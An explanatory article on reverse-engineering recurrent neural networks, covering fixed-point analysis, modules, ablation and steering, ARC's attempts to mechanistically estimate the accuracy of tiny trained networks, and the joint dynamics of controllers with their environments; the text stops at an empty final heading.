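# Understanding and controlling learned recurrent networks: modular dynamics, from small controllers to large models

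## What a recurrent controller is, and what it means to understand one

A recurrent controller is a neural network that carries an internal state from one moment to the next and uses it to choose actions. Researchers have trained such networks to steer cars, move robots and play puzzle games. An engineer specifies the target behaviour and a rule for adjusting the network's weights, but not the mechanism that training produces, so someone can know how a network was trained without knowing how it works. Technion's *Reverse engineering trained networks*, a page on the work of Omri Barak's laboratory, compares this to roughly understanding evolution without understanding how a particular organism works.

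Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover these mechanisms. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that a person understands how a network makes decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, an appealing explanation of a network shows little understanding until someone uses it to predict or change something.

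### Memory and the closed loop

A policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write a recurrent policy as two equations:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

a(t) = π(o(t), h(t))

Here o(t) is the observation at time t, a(t) is the action, and h(t) is the hidden state, a vector of numbers that summarises the past. In some policies, π gives probabilities, and the action is drawn at random from them. A policy without memory has no first equation. Its action depends on o(t) alone, so it cannot distinguish two situations that produce the same observation.

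Suppose a robot passes a lamp at the start of a corridor. A lamp on the left means "turn left at the far end", a lamp on the right means "turn right", and the junction looks the same either way. If the two lamps are equally common, no memoryless policy can get more than half the turns right on average. A recurrent policy can use the lamp's position to shift its hidden state in one of two directions, maintain that shift along the corridor, and use it to choose the turn. Both policies also have another kind of memory, because their weights store what they learned in training. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) makes the same distinction between long-term memory in the weights and short-term memory in persistent activity.

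A policy's actions also change what it observes next, forming a closed loop. In an open loop, the observations come from a recording and stay the same regardless of what the policy does. The difference matters even for a policy without memory. Let s be a car's signed distance from the middle of its lane, and let the policy steer by a = −k·s, so that the next distance is s + a = (1 − k)s. With k = 0.5, the distance halves at every step. With k = 2.5, each correction leaves the car 1.5 times as far from the middle, on the other side, until it runs off the road. Given recorded observations, both policies would steer towards the middle every time. Li and colleagues therefore analyse the environment and the hidden state together as a joint state (s(t), h(t)).

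### One unit that stores one bit

The lamp memory needs only one unit:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t))

The function tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. The input u(t) encodes the observation as +3 for the right-hand lamp, −3 for the left-hand lamp and 0 in the empty corridor. The robot turns right at the junction if h is positive. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) used a unit of this form, with an adjustable weight in place of the 2, as a minimal test of whether a network can hold one bit of information despite noise.

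A fixed point is a state that the update maps to itself while the input stays constant. With u = 0, the fixed points are the solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are 0 and about ±0.9575. The slope of the update at a fixed point, 2(1 − h²), determines whether small disturbances grow or shrink. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small disturbance doubles at every step and the state moves away from 0. At ±0.9575 the slope is about 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size in one step. These two points are attractors, which means that nearby states converge on them. Every negative state ends at −0.9575 and every positive state at +0.9575. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin, and the stored bit is which basin the state is in.

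Now let the unit rest at −0.9575 and give it a pulse lasting one step.

| Pulse | State after the pulse | One step later | Two steps later | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.724 | −0.895 | −0.946 | −0.9575 |
| +3 | +0.795 | +0.920 | +0.951 | +0.9575 |

The pulse of +3 flips the bit and the pulse of +1 does not. We can predict this without running the unit, because the point 0 separates the basins. A pulse flips the bit exactly when 2 × (−0.9575) + u is positive, that is, when u exceeds 1.915. A pulse of 1.9 is slightly too small. It leaves the state at −0.015, and the state stays near 0 for several steps before dropping back.

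A held input has a different threshold. Holding u at a positive value moves the fixed points, bringing the lower attractor and the unstable point closer together. At u ≈ 0.53 they meet and vanish, which is called a bifurcation. Below that value, the unit never flips, however long the input lasts. Above it, only the positive attractor remains, so the bit flips if the input lasts long enough; for u = +1 that takes three steps. Bengio and colleagues describe the same threshold for the general unit and note that it rises with the self-weight, so a strongly self-connected unit is harder to disturb. A unit with a self-weight below 1 has no memory, because its only fixed point is 0, which is stable.

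This robustness makes the network harder to train. Gradient descent adjusts weights according to how much an early state affects a late one, and near an attractor that effect shrinks by a factor of 0.17 per step. After ten steps, about sixteen billionths of it remains. Bengio and colleagues showed that, in general, the contraction that protects a stored bit from noise in attractors of this kind also shrinks the learning signal.

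Changing the sign of the self-weight makes the unit oscillate instead of holding a value. Under h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)), the state alternates between +0.9575 and −0.9575, and it returns to this alternation after a small disturbance. This is the simplest discrete analogue of a limit cycle, a closed path of states that nearby trajectories approach. Li and colleagues report limit cycles in trained policies.

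### Finding the fixed points of a trained network

With many units, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, which lists how much each component of the next state changes when each component of the present state changes a little. Its eigenvalues are the growth factors along particular directions. A disturbance along one of these directions dies out if the eigenvalue's magnitude is less than 1 and grows if it is greater than 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and add rotation. A fixed point can therefore attract along most directions and repel along a few, which makes it a saddle.

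Saddles are hard to find. Running a network forward leads to its attractors, and running it backwards leads to points that repel in every direction, but neither leads to a saddle. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, got round this by treating the search as a minimisation. They worked in continuous time, where a function F gives the velocity of the state x, and defined

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

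which is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state moves slowly. For a network that updates in steps, the matching quantity is ½|f(h, u) − h|². A computer starts from many states that the network visits during its task and slides downhill on q. In the one-unit memory, every start between −0.44 and +0.44 slides to 0, the very point that the running unit avoids. The analyst then replaces the network near each point found by its linear approximation and reads off the eigenvalues.

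Their main demonstration was a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each output had to show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network had to store eight memories. The search found 26 distinct fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and two more were saddles with four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test whether the saddles played a part in switching between memories, Sussillo and Barak gradually raised the size of one pulse from 0 to 1. Intermediate pulses brought the state closer and closer to a saddle, until a large enough pulse made it cross to the other memory. The point 0 plays the same role in the one-unit case.

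A second network, of 200 units, produced a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, each set by a constant input. This case was harder for the method because the state circles far from any fixed point. But each loop had a fixed point in its middle with two unstable directions, and the rotation frequency given by that point's eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency.

The third network had 100 units and output the average of the last two pulses, so it had to hold two continuous quantities. The search found a sheet of points where the state barely drifts, with only two true fixed points. Such slow points are good enough for a task that ends before the drift matters. Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points, and compared their behavior with the network's after random pulses. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value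 and 0.074 for shifting the previous one into the older slot.

Some theory supports approximating a network with a linear system. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem, under which a system close to a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation if the point is hyperbolic (for a stepwise update, if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1). The theorem does not specify how close the system must be. It is also least useful for memories of continuous quantities, because their eigenvalues are very near 1. Such memories are fairly common. For example, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) found a line of near-fixed points in networks trained to judge the sentiment of text.

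The method is still in use, and its results depend on the analyst's choices. Sussillo and Barak used a cutoff of q ≤ 10⁻⁴ to draw their sheet of slow points. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) counts a state as fixed only if q < 10⁻¹⁰, and runs the search from six starting states for each of two rhythms. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 starting states. No number of starting states proves that the search has found every fixed point. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) gives a procedure that does find them all, but it applies only to networks of piecewise-linear units whose recurrent weights act through a few directions. The amount of computation it needs grows polynomially with the number of units.

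Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the technique would help with more complex ones. Controllers add another difficulty because the search holds the input constant or sets it to zero, but in a closed loop the input keeps changing in response to the policy.

### What counts as a module

Fixed points describe the state of a whole network. To understand a network in parts, researchers also look for modules, a word they use in several senses. A structural module is a group of units connected more densely to one another than to the rest of the network, and it can be looked for in the weights without running the network. A functional module is a part whose removal harms one function and spares others, so finding one requires an experiment. Other researchers look for a subspace, a set of directions in activation space that need not line up with single neurons.

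An example with two units shows how these senses differ. Suppose the robot's lamp memory is the sum h₁ + h₂ and its speed is the difference h₁ − h₂. Deleting either unit damages both functions. Subtracting the average of the two values from each unit sets the sum to zero and leaves the difference unchanged, which erases the memory without affecting the speed. The memory's functional module is therefore a direction, which deleting neurons one at a time would never isolate. Sharkey and colleagues regard this as common in trained networks, where both single neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) respond to several kinds of feature.

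Where the boundary came from also matters. An engineer who trains one network for vision and another for steering sets a boundary in advance, although the steering network may still learn to do some of the visual processing. If a boundary arises in training instead, nothing marks where it is, and there may be no boundary to find. Some training methods fall in between. They reward short or local connections, which encourages boundaries to form without specifying where. Recovering a boundary that a designer drew is weak evidence for a method, because the analyst knew where to look.

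### Probes, ablation, steering and superposition

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. An analyst might record the robot's hidden state halfway down the corridor on a thousand runs, label each record with the lamp that was on, and train a classifier to predict the label. Success shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the policy uses it, which Sharkey and colleagues count among the main problems with probes. If the robot tends to drift towards the wall on the lamp's side, the probe could recover the label from a unit that tracks the robot's distance from one wall, even if the turn never depended on that unit.

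Ablation means removing or zeroing a part to see what depends on it. Setting h to 0 in mid-corridor erases the one-unit memory's bit. The state sits on the unstable point until noise tips it one way, so the turn is random. Harm to the turns alone is ambiguous, because remembering the lamp may just be harder than avoiding walls, in which case damage anywhere would spoil the turns first. Difficulty cannot explain a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms only the turns and removing part B harms only the avoidance of walls. An ablation can also put a network into states it never reaches in normal use, so some of the harm may come from the unfamiliar state.

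Steering means changing behaviour in a predicted direction by editing activations or weights. Adding 2 to the sum inside the tanh for one step, anywhere in the corridor, sends a left-bound robot to the right, because 2 exceeds 1.915. The prediction has to come before the edit, because a change in behaviour that wasn't predicted shows only that the edited part has an effect.

Superposition makes all of these harder. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, two neurons can store three features as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, with the first arrow along neuron 1. A feature's reading is the projection of the state onto its arrow. If only one feature is active, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −½, so the three are easy to tell apart. If all three are active at once, the arrows cancel, so the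 scheme works only for features that are seldom active together. Deleting neuron 2 leaves the first feature unchanged but makes the other two indistinguishable. An analyst who saw only that ablation might report that one neuron serves one function, when the two neurons jointly encode all three features.

### Four tests of understanding

The first test of a claim to understand a recurrent controller is whether it predicts behaviour on inputs that weren't used to form the claim. For the lamp memory, the threshold of 1.915 is such a prediction, and testing one more pulse can refute it. The second test is whether the analyst can localise a function by naming a part whose removal harms that function and spares the rest. A claim can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a clean double dissociation shows where the lamp memory is but doesn't predict which pulse would flip it.

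A third test is whether we can change the behaviour as intended without unwanted side effects. An edit that redirects the turn but also makes the robot hit walls has partly failed. Sharkey and colleagues would go further and compare interpretability tools with other ways of reaching the same engineering goal. They report that few evaluations do this on tasks that weren't chosen to favour the tool, and that the tools have not proved consistently useful in those that do.

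The fourth test is how much of the network's overall performance the explanation accounts for. An account of one mechanism can be correct and still cover a small share of what the network does. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case from 2024 in which researchers replaced activations inside OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with a reconstruction built from a dictionary of 16 million candidate features. The model's predictions were then no better than those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Sussillo and Barak's patchwork of linear systems was tested in a similar way on a far smaller network. A stricter version of the test requires a mechanistic estimate, a performance figure computed from the weights without running the network on sampled inputs. For the lamp memory, that estimate is exact. The robot makes every turn correctly, however long the corridor, as long as the noise in u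 stays below 0.53 in size.

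## Recurrent networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The lamp memory has a single recurrent weight, set by hand, so its performance is easy to work out. Even very small trained networks can be much harder to analyze. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe, released a collection of recurrent networks and transformers (the architecture behind most language models) with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The accompanying post, ARC's *AlgZoo*, reports that the largest network its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and that they failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

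Each of these networks takes a short list of numbers as input and outputs an answer. The answer has no effect on the input, so the networks are not controllers. They show how fully recurrent dynamics can be explained when there is no environment to complicate them.

ARC has spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A network with d hidden neurons reads n numbers, x(0) to x(n−1), one per step:

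h(0) = 0

h(t+1) = ReLU(W_h h(t) + W_x x(t))

logits = W_o h(n)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The logits are scores, one for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The matrices W_x, W_h and W_o have d, d² and nd entries, which gives the parameter counts below. Accuracy is measured on numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

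| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Sequence length | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | understood |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | "more-or-less" understood |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | not understood |

### An estimate deduced from the weights

ARC equates an explanation of a trained network with a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the quantity that training minimises. For these networks, the researchers estimate accuracy, which is closely related to loss. Running the network on a thousand random sequences and counting the right answers also estimates accuracy, but does not explain it.

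ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a function of n bits. Suppose a crude analysis of the function's structure suggests an average output of 0, but running it on a hundred inputs gives 1 every time. Sampling estimates the average as 1, assuming the hundred inputs are representative. A mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ. It includes the hundred known outputs but keeps the estimate of 0 for the other inputs, because nothing in the analysis connects them to the ones tested.

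A mechanistic estimate need not be a proof. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including incidental ones, and ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this makes proofs unworkable for large networks. ARC instead proposes assuming that there is no further structure until someone points some out. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, which nobody has proved. A later discovery can therefore overturn the estimate.

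A mechanistic estimate can also be very poor. For a network that picks one of ten positions, "10%" is a mechanistic estimate that needs no analysis. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

Methods for estimating a network's accuracy can be compared by their squared error for a given amount of computation. Sampling N sequences gives a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the true accuracy. For the 432-parameter network, 10,000 sequences give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points and take about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. A mechanistic method has to do at least as well with the same computation. ARC conjectures that such a method always exists if it receives a suitable explanation of the network, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. The conjecture as first stated had a loophole, because the explanation could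 contain the answer. The corrected version requires good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The other measure, surprise accounting, counts in bits how much coincidence remains after an explanation. It adds the surprise of the explanation (the checks that happened to come out right) to the surprise of the behaviour given the explanation. ARC demonstrates it on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each output, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit, since it might have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, so the surprise of the behaviour falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The complete explanation is that one half of the circuit is the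 exact negation of the other, so one of the two is always TRUE. Checking this adds another 22 bits, one for each matching pair of gates or gate inputs, which makes the total 23 bits, with no surprise left in the behaviour.

ARC calls a network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. If training had to search through about 2⁴⁰ candidates to find weights this good, a 40-bit explanation leaves nothing unexplained. Both numbers are rough. The number of bits a check takes depends on which alternatives the analyst counts. If the circuit's last gate could have been a third type, noticing that it was an OR would have taken more than 1 bit.

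### Ten parameters

ARC's analysis of the smallest network led to a hand-built version that is always right. Its weights are:

W_x = (+1, −1)

W_h = (−1 +1; +1 −1)

W_o = (+1 −1; −1 +1)

A semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. If this network receives 3 and then 1, its state after the first number is ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0). At the second step, the recurrent weights turn (3, 0) into (−3, 3), the input adds (1, −1), and ReLU turns the sum (−2, 2) into (0, 2). The logits are (0 − 2, 0 + 2) = (−2, 2). The network picks position 1 (counting from 0), the position of the smaller number.

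The same steps work for any pair. Whether x(0) is positive or negative, the recurrent weights turn the first state into (−x(0), x(0)). The final state is therefore ReLU(x(1) − x(0)) in the first neuron and ReLU(x(0) − x(1)) in the second. The logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0 is 2(x(0) − x(1)), which is positive exactly when the second number is smaller. This gives a mechanistic estimate of 100% accuracy without running the network.

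The trained network has a similar design with less tidy numbers. Rescaling its neurons makes the input weights exactly +1 and −1 without changing any answer, and the other weights then have the same signs as in the hand-built version. Because ReLU is linear on either side of zero, the difference between the logits is a linear function, a₀x(0) − a₁x(1), within each of six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane. Both coefficients are positive in every region, but their values vary between regions. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The other two contain the line x(0) = x(1) and so include inputs that are nearly tied. In each of these two regions, the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

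The error rate follows from that last figure. The network switches its answer along a line that is rotated from x(0) = x(1) by half of 1/2,048 of a radian, so its wrong answers lie in two thin wedges between the lines, one on each side of the origin. Together the wedges cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the network errs about once in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 pairs, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this closely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

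The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four recurrent ones, 4 for the comparisons in the four easy regions, and about 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC judges that this plausibly matches the optimisation, since training probably had to push the coefficients that close together, and counts the network as understood.

### Why checking every region stops working

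Two neurons over two steps give only six regions. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, because each neuron's boundaries can divide the existing regions again at every step. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and runs for 10 steps, so each input sequence determines 160 on-off states.

Checking every region would take far more computation than sampling, and even an accurate list of what the network does in each one would not explain the network. At 32 bits per weight, the 432 weights hold 13,824 bits, which limits how much selection could have occurred during training. A description that uses one bit for each of 14,000 regions is already longer than the weights.

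The 32-parameter network is too deep for this approach on its own. ARC's researchers found approximate symmetries in its weights, which let them use one calculation for several regions, and produced two estimates of its accuracy using different amounts of computation. A single estimate might be accurate by luck, so they added noise to the weights many times and averaged the squared error over the altered networks. The method roughly matched sampling. They think they have more or less a full understanding under surprise accounting too, though they call this less clear. As with the smaller network, the analysis let them build a better one by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

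### What is known about the 432-parameter network

For the largest of the three, ARC's researchers looked for groups of neurons that receive almost nothing from the rest. Neurons 2 and 4 form one. With their weights rounded to whole numbers, they follow

h₂(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) + h₄(t))

h₄(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − h₂(t) − h₄(t))

Neurons 2 and 4 together keep a running maximum. Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it, or 0 if it did not. Their sum is the largest number so far (or 0 if every number has been negative). Neurons 6, 7 and 1 take input from this pair and from one another. The table traces the five neurons on the numbers 2, 5, 4 and 1, again with rounded weights.

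| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same quantity with the second-to-last number left out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-to-last. In the bottom row, neuron 1 leaves out the 5, so its value is 4 − 1 = 3. Leave-one-out maxima help with the task because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it.

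The fixed-point analysis of Sussillo and Barak would find part of this. If the input stays below the running maximum, neuron 4 is off and neuron 2 copies its own value, so every non-negative value of neuron 2 is a fixed point and the pair can store a continuous quantity. But we cannot tell how often the network gives the right answer just from knowing that it stores a maximum.

ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy, but it uses 22 hidden neurons, compared with 16 in the trained network. Most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built one. Five have sparse weights that can be read as above, while most of the other eleven have denser connections. The rounding also introduces errors that the analysis does not track, and these grow as one neuron's description builds on another's. So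 there is no adequate estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

Readers of the post on the forum LessWrong took up the network too. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that a formula fits the recurrent input to each:

a(δ) × M + b(δ) × max(S, 0)

M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since the largest arrived. The fit has an R² of 0.992, but only about 0.95 on some subsets. It agrees with ARC's reading of neurons 1, 6 and 7, since a leave-one-out maximum equals S when the number left out is the largest and M otherwise. The reader offered it as a partial explanation. The reader derived it from recorded activations, had only some idea of how the weights produce them, and did not explain how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

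Another reader, Martin Keane, set every input to zero except the two largest, and accuracy rose to 100%, so the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly, so ablating single neurons doesn't isolate a part that serves one function. Keane described a hidden state that moves along a spiral over time, with its angle encoding a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, distinguishes whether the largest or the second-largest number comes first. Once the on-off pattern of the neurons is fixed, the remaining steps reduce to multiplication by a single matrix, which Keane could study through its eigenvalues. The dynamics differ considerably between the two orders. The largest eigenvalue has a magnitude between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number comes first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when the second-largest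 does.

A reply under the post said Keane seemed to be getting close and asked whether he could turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy. To do that, he would have to deduce from the weights the correlations he had observed in recordings. The request is reasonable, because a description can fit the activations very well without determining the accuracy. Mistakes happen when two logits are nearly equal, and a small error in the description can then change the answer. The two-number case also leaves out the eight numbers that cause the mistakes.

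### Whether the standard is too strict

ARC set the 432-parameter network as a public challenge, asking for a method that matches sampling, and ARC's blog has announced no solution. ARC's later successes have been with untrained networks. In May 2026, its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported an algorithm for randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, which have no recurrence. The algorithm passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers, and at a width of 256 it sometimes matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It relies on the weights being random, because it ignores complicated dependencies between neurons that training can make important. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder, because they reuse the same weights at every step.

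In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), the organisation's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network.

Much of this is unnecessary for controlling a network. If only the average accuracy matters, sampling is the better way to estimate it. One threshold is enough to predict which pulse flips the lamp memory, and researchers have steered a Sokoban-playing network while understanding only part of it. ARC's partial analysis was enough to design a more accurate network, even though the trained one remains unexplained.

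ARC's standard also does not require that a person be able to read the explanation, which may be as long and opaque as the network if an algorithm can use it. An estimate could therefore pass both of ARC's measures without showing an engineer which weight to change. The standard belongs with the test of how much of a network's performance an explanation accounts for, and meeting it is little evidence that anyone can localise or edit a function.

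A strict standard is much easier to justify when failures are rare. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates. A description that covers 99.2% of the variance doesn't help here, because the catastrophe may lie in the remaining 0.8%. ARC's standard therefore seems too demanding for steering a network, but about right for promising that a network will almost never fail.

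No one has yet met it for a trained recurrent network of even 432 parameters, and it would be harder to meet for a controller. AlgZoo's inputs come from a fixed, known distribution, but a controller's outputs affect its later inputs, so an estimate would have to track the joint state of the environment and the network.

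## Controllers studied together with their environment

Consider a mass on a frictionless track, pushed by a network. At each step the position p changes by the velocity, and the velocity changes by the push u. The network observes the position but not the velocity, and has to bring the mass to rest at 0. Here are two possible controllers:

u(t) = −0.5p(t)

u(t) = −0.5p(t) + 0.4p(t−1)

The first controller needs one unit with no recurrent weight, and the second needs another unit to hold the previous position. If the input stays constant, both networks reach a fixed point within two steps, and every eigenvalue of their Jacobians is 0, which is as stable as a fixed point can be. But they behave very differently when attached to a mass that starts at rest at position 1.

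| Step | Position under the first controller | Position under the second controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −2.75 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 7.5 | −0.07 |
| 20 | 56 | −0.01 |

The first controller doesn't use velocity, so the mass overshoots 0 by more on each swing. The second equals −0.1p(t) − 0.4(p(t) − p(t−1)). The difference between successive positions is the velocity, so the last term acts as a brake.

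A search for fixed points cannot distinguish the two controllers, because when the input is held constant, the push no longer affects the observed position.

The mass task comes from Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, who analyse it by stacking the position, velocity and hidden state into one joint state s. If the network is linear, then

s(t+1) = P s(t), with P = (A, Bzᵀ; mCA, W)

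In P, the block A describes how the mass moves by itself, Bzᵀ describes how the network's output pushes it, mCA describes how the new position enters the network, and W contains the recurrent weights. An analysis of the network alone includes only W. For the first controller, the largest eigenvalues of P are 1 ± 0.71i, with a magnitude of 1.22, so the swings grow by about 22% per step. For the second, the largest magnitude is 0.80, so the swings die out.

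The idea is much older than these networks. *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (Beer, 1995) modelled an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems that together produce the agent's behaviour.

### Fixed points in a pendulum controller and a walking robot

A network's fixed points can still be informative if we compare them with the task. Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, trained recurrent networks of 64 units to balance a pendulum upright by applying torque. They gave some networks the angle and angular velocity and others only the angle. They then followed the hidden dynamics of the angle-only networks over 100 weight updates.

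Training shaped the hidden states into a ring, which suits an angle because neither has end points. A stable fixed point associated with the upright pendulum appeared and gradually moved towards the region of state space that represents the goal. An unstable fixed point associated with the hanging pendulum appeared later. The pendulum itself has the opposite stabilities, since it falls from the upright position and settles at the bottom. We therefore cannot conclude from the network's stable point alone that the pendulum will stay up. That depends on the torques the network applies when the pendulum starts to fall.

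Across five training runs, the reward was closer to its final value when the stable fixed point was closer to its final position. The correlation was statistically significant, but almost anything that improves steadily during training would correlate with reward. Huang and colleagues did not move the fixed point to see whether the reward changed.

An earlier study, *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023), applied the same search to a harder control problem, controlling a simulated four-legged robot called ANYmal. The controllers used an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates regulate what it stores. Training traced the effect of each weight back through 16 time steps for one controller and 4 for another. The 16-step controller reliably withstood sideways forces of at least three times the robot's body weight. The 4-step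 controller's limit was between 1.5 and 2.5 times body weight, depending on the direction.

With sensory input set to zero, the sturdier controller had three fixed points, one of them a saddle, and the fragile one had seven, four of them saddles. When commanded to stand still, the sturdier robot balanced without moving its feet, while the fragile one stepped in place. The researchers connect the stepping to the more complicated arrangement of fixed points. This is weak evidence, because it compares only one network of each kind and a walking robot never has zero sensory input. The fragile robot also kept walking when the researchers zeroed its recurrent state. It seems to have relied mostly on sensory input, so the fixed points of its recurrence may have had little effect on how it walked.

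Rush and colleagues also disturbed the sturdier controller's hidden state while the loop was running. Pushing the state along its direction of travel shifted the timing of the gait, but pushing it at right angles to that direction had almost no effect. A limit cycle should respond this way, because a disturbance across the cycle dies out, while one along it leaves the system on the same path, ahead of or behind where it would have been.

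### Learning inside the loop

The loop also affects how a network learns. Ger and Barak trained two identical 100-unit networks on the mass task. One controlled the mass during training, in episodes of 50 steps, and its loss was the average squared distance of the position and velocity from zero. The other trained in open loop, where it received random inputs and learned to copy the outputs of a teacher network that had already learned the task.

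Both networks ended up with similar control strategies but learned them in different ways. The closed-loop network improved quickly, plateaued, and then improved again. Partway through training, the open-loop network became much worse at controlling the mass, even as it got better at copying the teacher. Its error in controlling the mass later fell by about four orders of magnitude, while its training error fell by only about one.

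The two controllers in the table show how this can happen. Suppose the second is the teacher and its inputs are independent random numbers with variance 1. A student that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. If the student learns the weight of −0.5 on the present position but leaves the weight on the previous position at 0, its error falls to 0.16. The student now copies the teacher much more closely, but it is identical to the first controller, which drives the mass away.

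To explain the closed-loop case, Ger and Barak simplified the network by making it linear, fixing its input weights and restricting its recurrent weights to a rank-one matrix, W = uvᵀ. The joint behaviour of the network and the mass then depends on only four numbers, each measuring how well two of the weight vectors align. Their theory divides learning into three stages.

In the first stage, the network learns to push against the current position. The eigenvalues that matter are 1 ± √σ, where σ is the alignment of the input and output weights. Their magnitude is above 1 for any negative σ, so the loop is unstable. Training still favours a small negative σ because episodes are short. A mass that starts at 0 with velocity v ends a 50-step episode 50v away if nothing pushes it. With σ = −0.01, it swings back and forth and stays within about 13v during the episode. The swings grow by 0.5% per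 step, which is too slow to do much harm in 50 steps.

In the second stage, the plateau, the network has to infer the velocity to stabilise the loop, which requires changes to its recurrent weights. Ger and Barak found that a loss based only on long-run stability and one based only on the first few steps both predicted the wrong path for the eigenvalues during this stage. A mixture of the two matched the observed path, a zigzag in which the two aims pull in nearly opposite directions. The theory also predicted that shorter episodes would push the leading eigenvalue away from stability and longer ones towards it. Ger and Barak saw this when they trained networks from the same initial weights with different episode lengths.

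The plateau ends when the leading eigenvalues of P fall below 1 in magnitude. In the third stage, the network refines a loop that is already stable, and the mass reaches the target quickly without oscillating.

A second task, in which a network moved a cursor to follow a target made up of several sine waves, produced a similar staircase. The closed-loop network learned slow waves before fast ones, and temporarily got worse at the slowest wave while learning the next one. The theory covers only the linear case, and both tasks provide a useful error signal at every step. It is still an open question whether the same stages appear when rewards are rare.

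### Cycles in mazes and games

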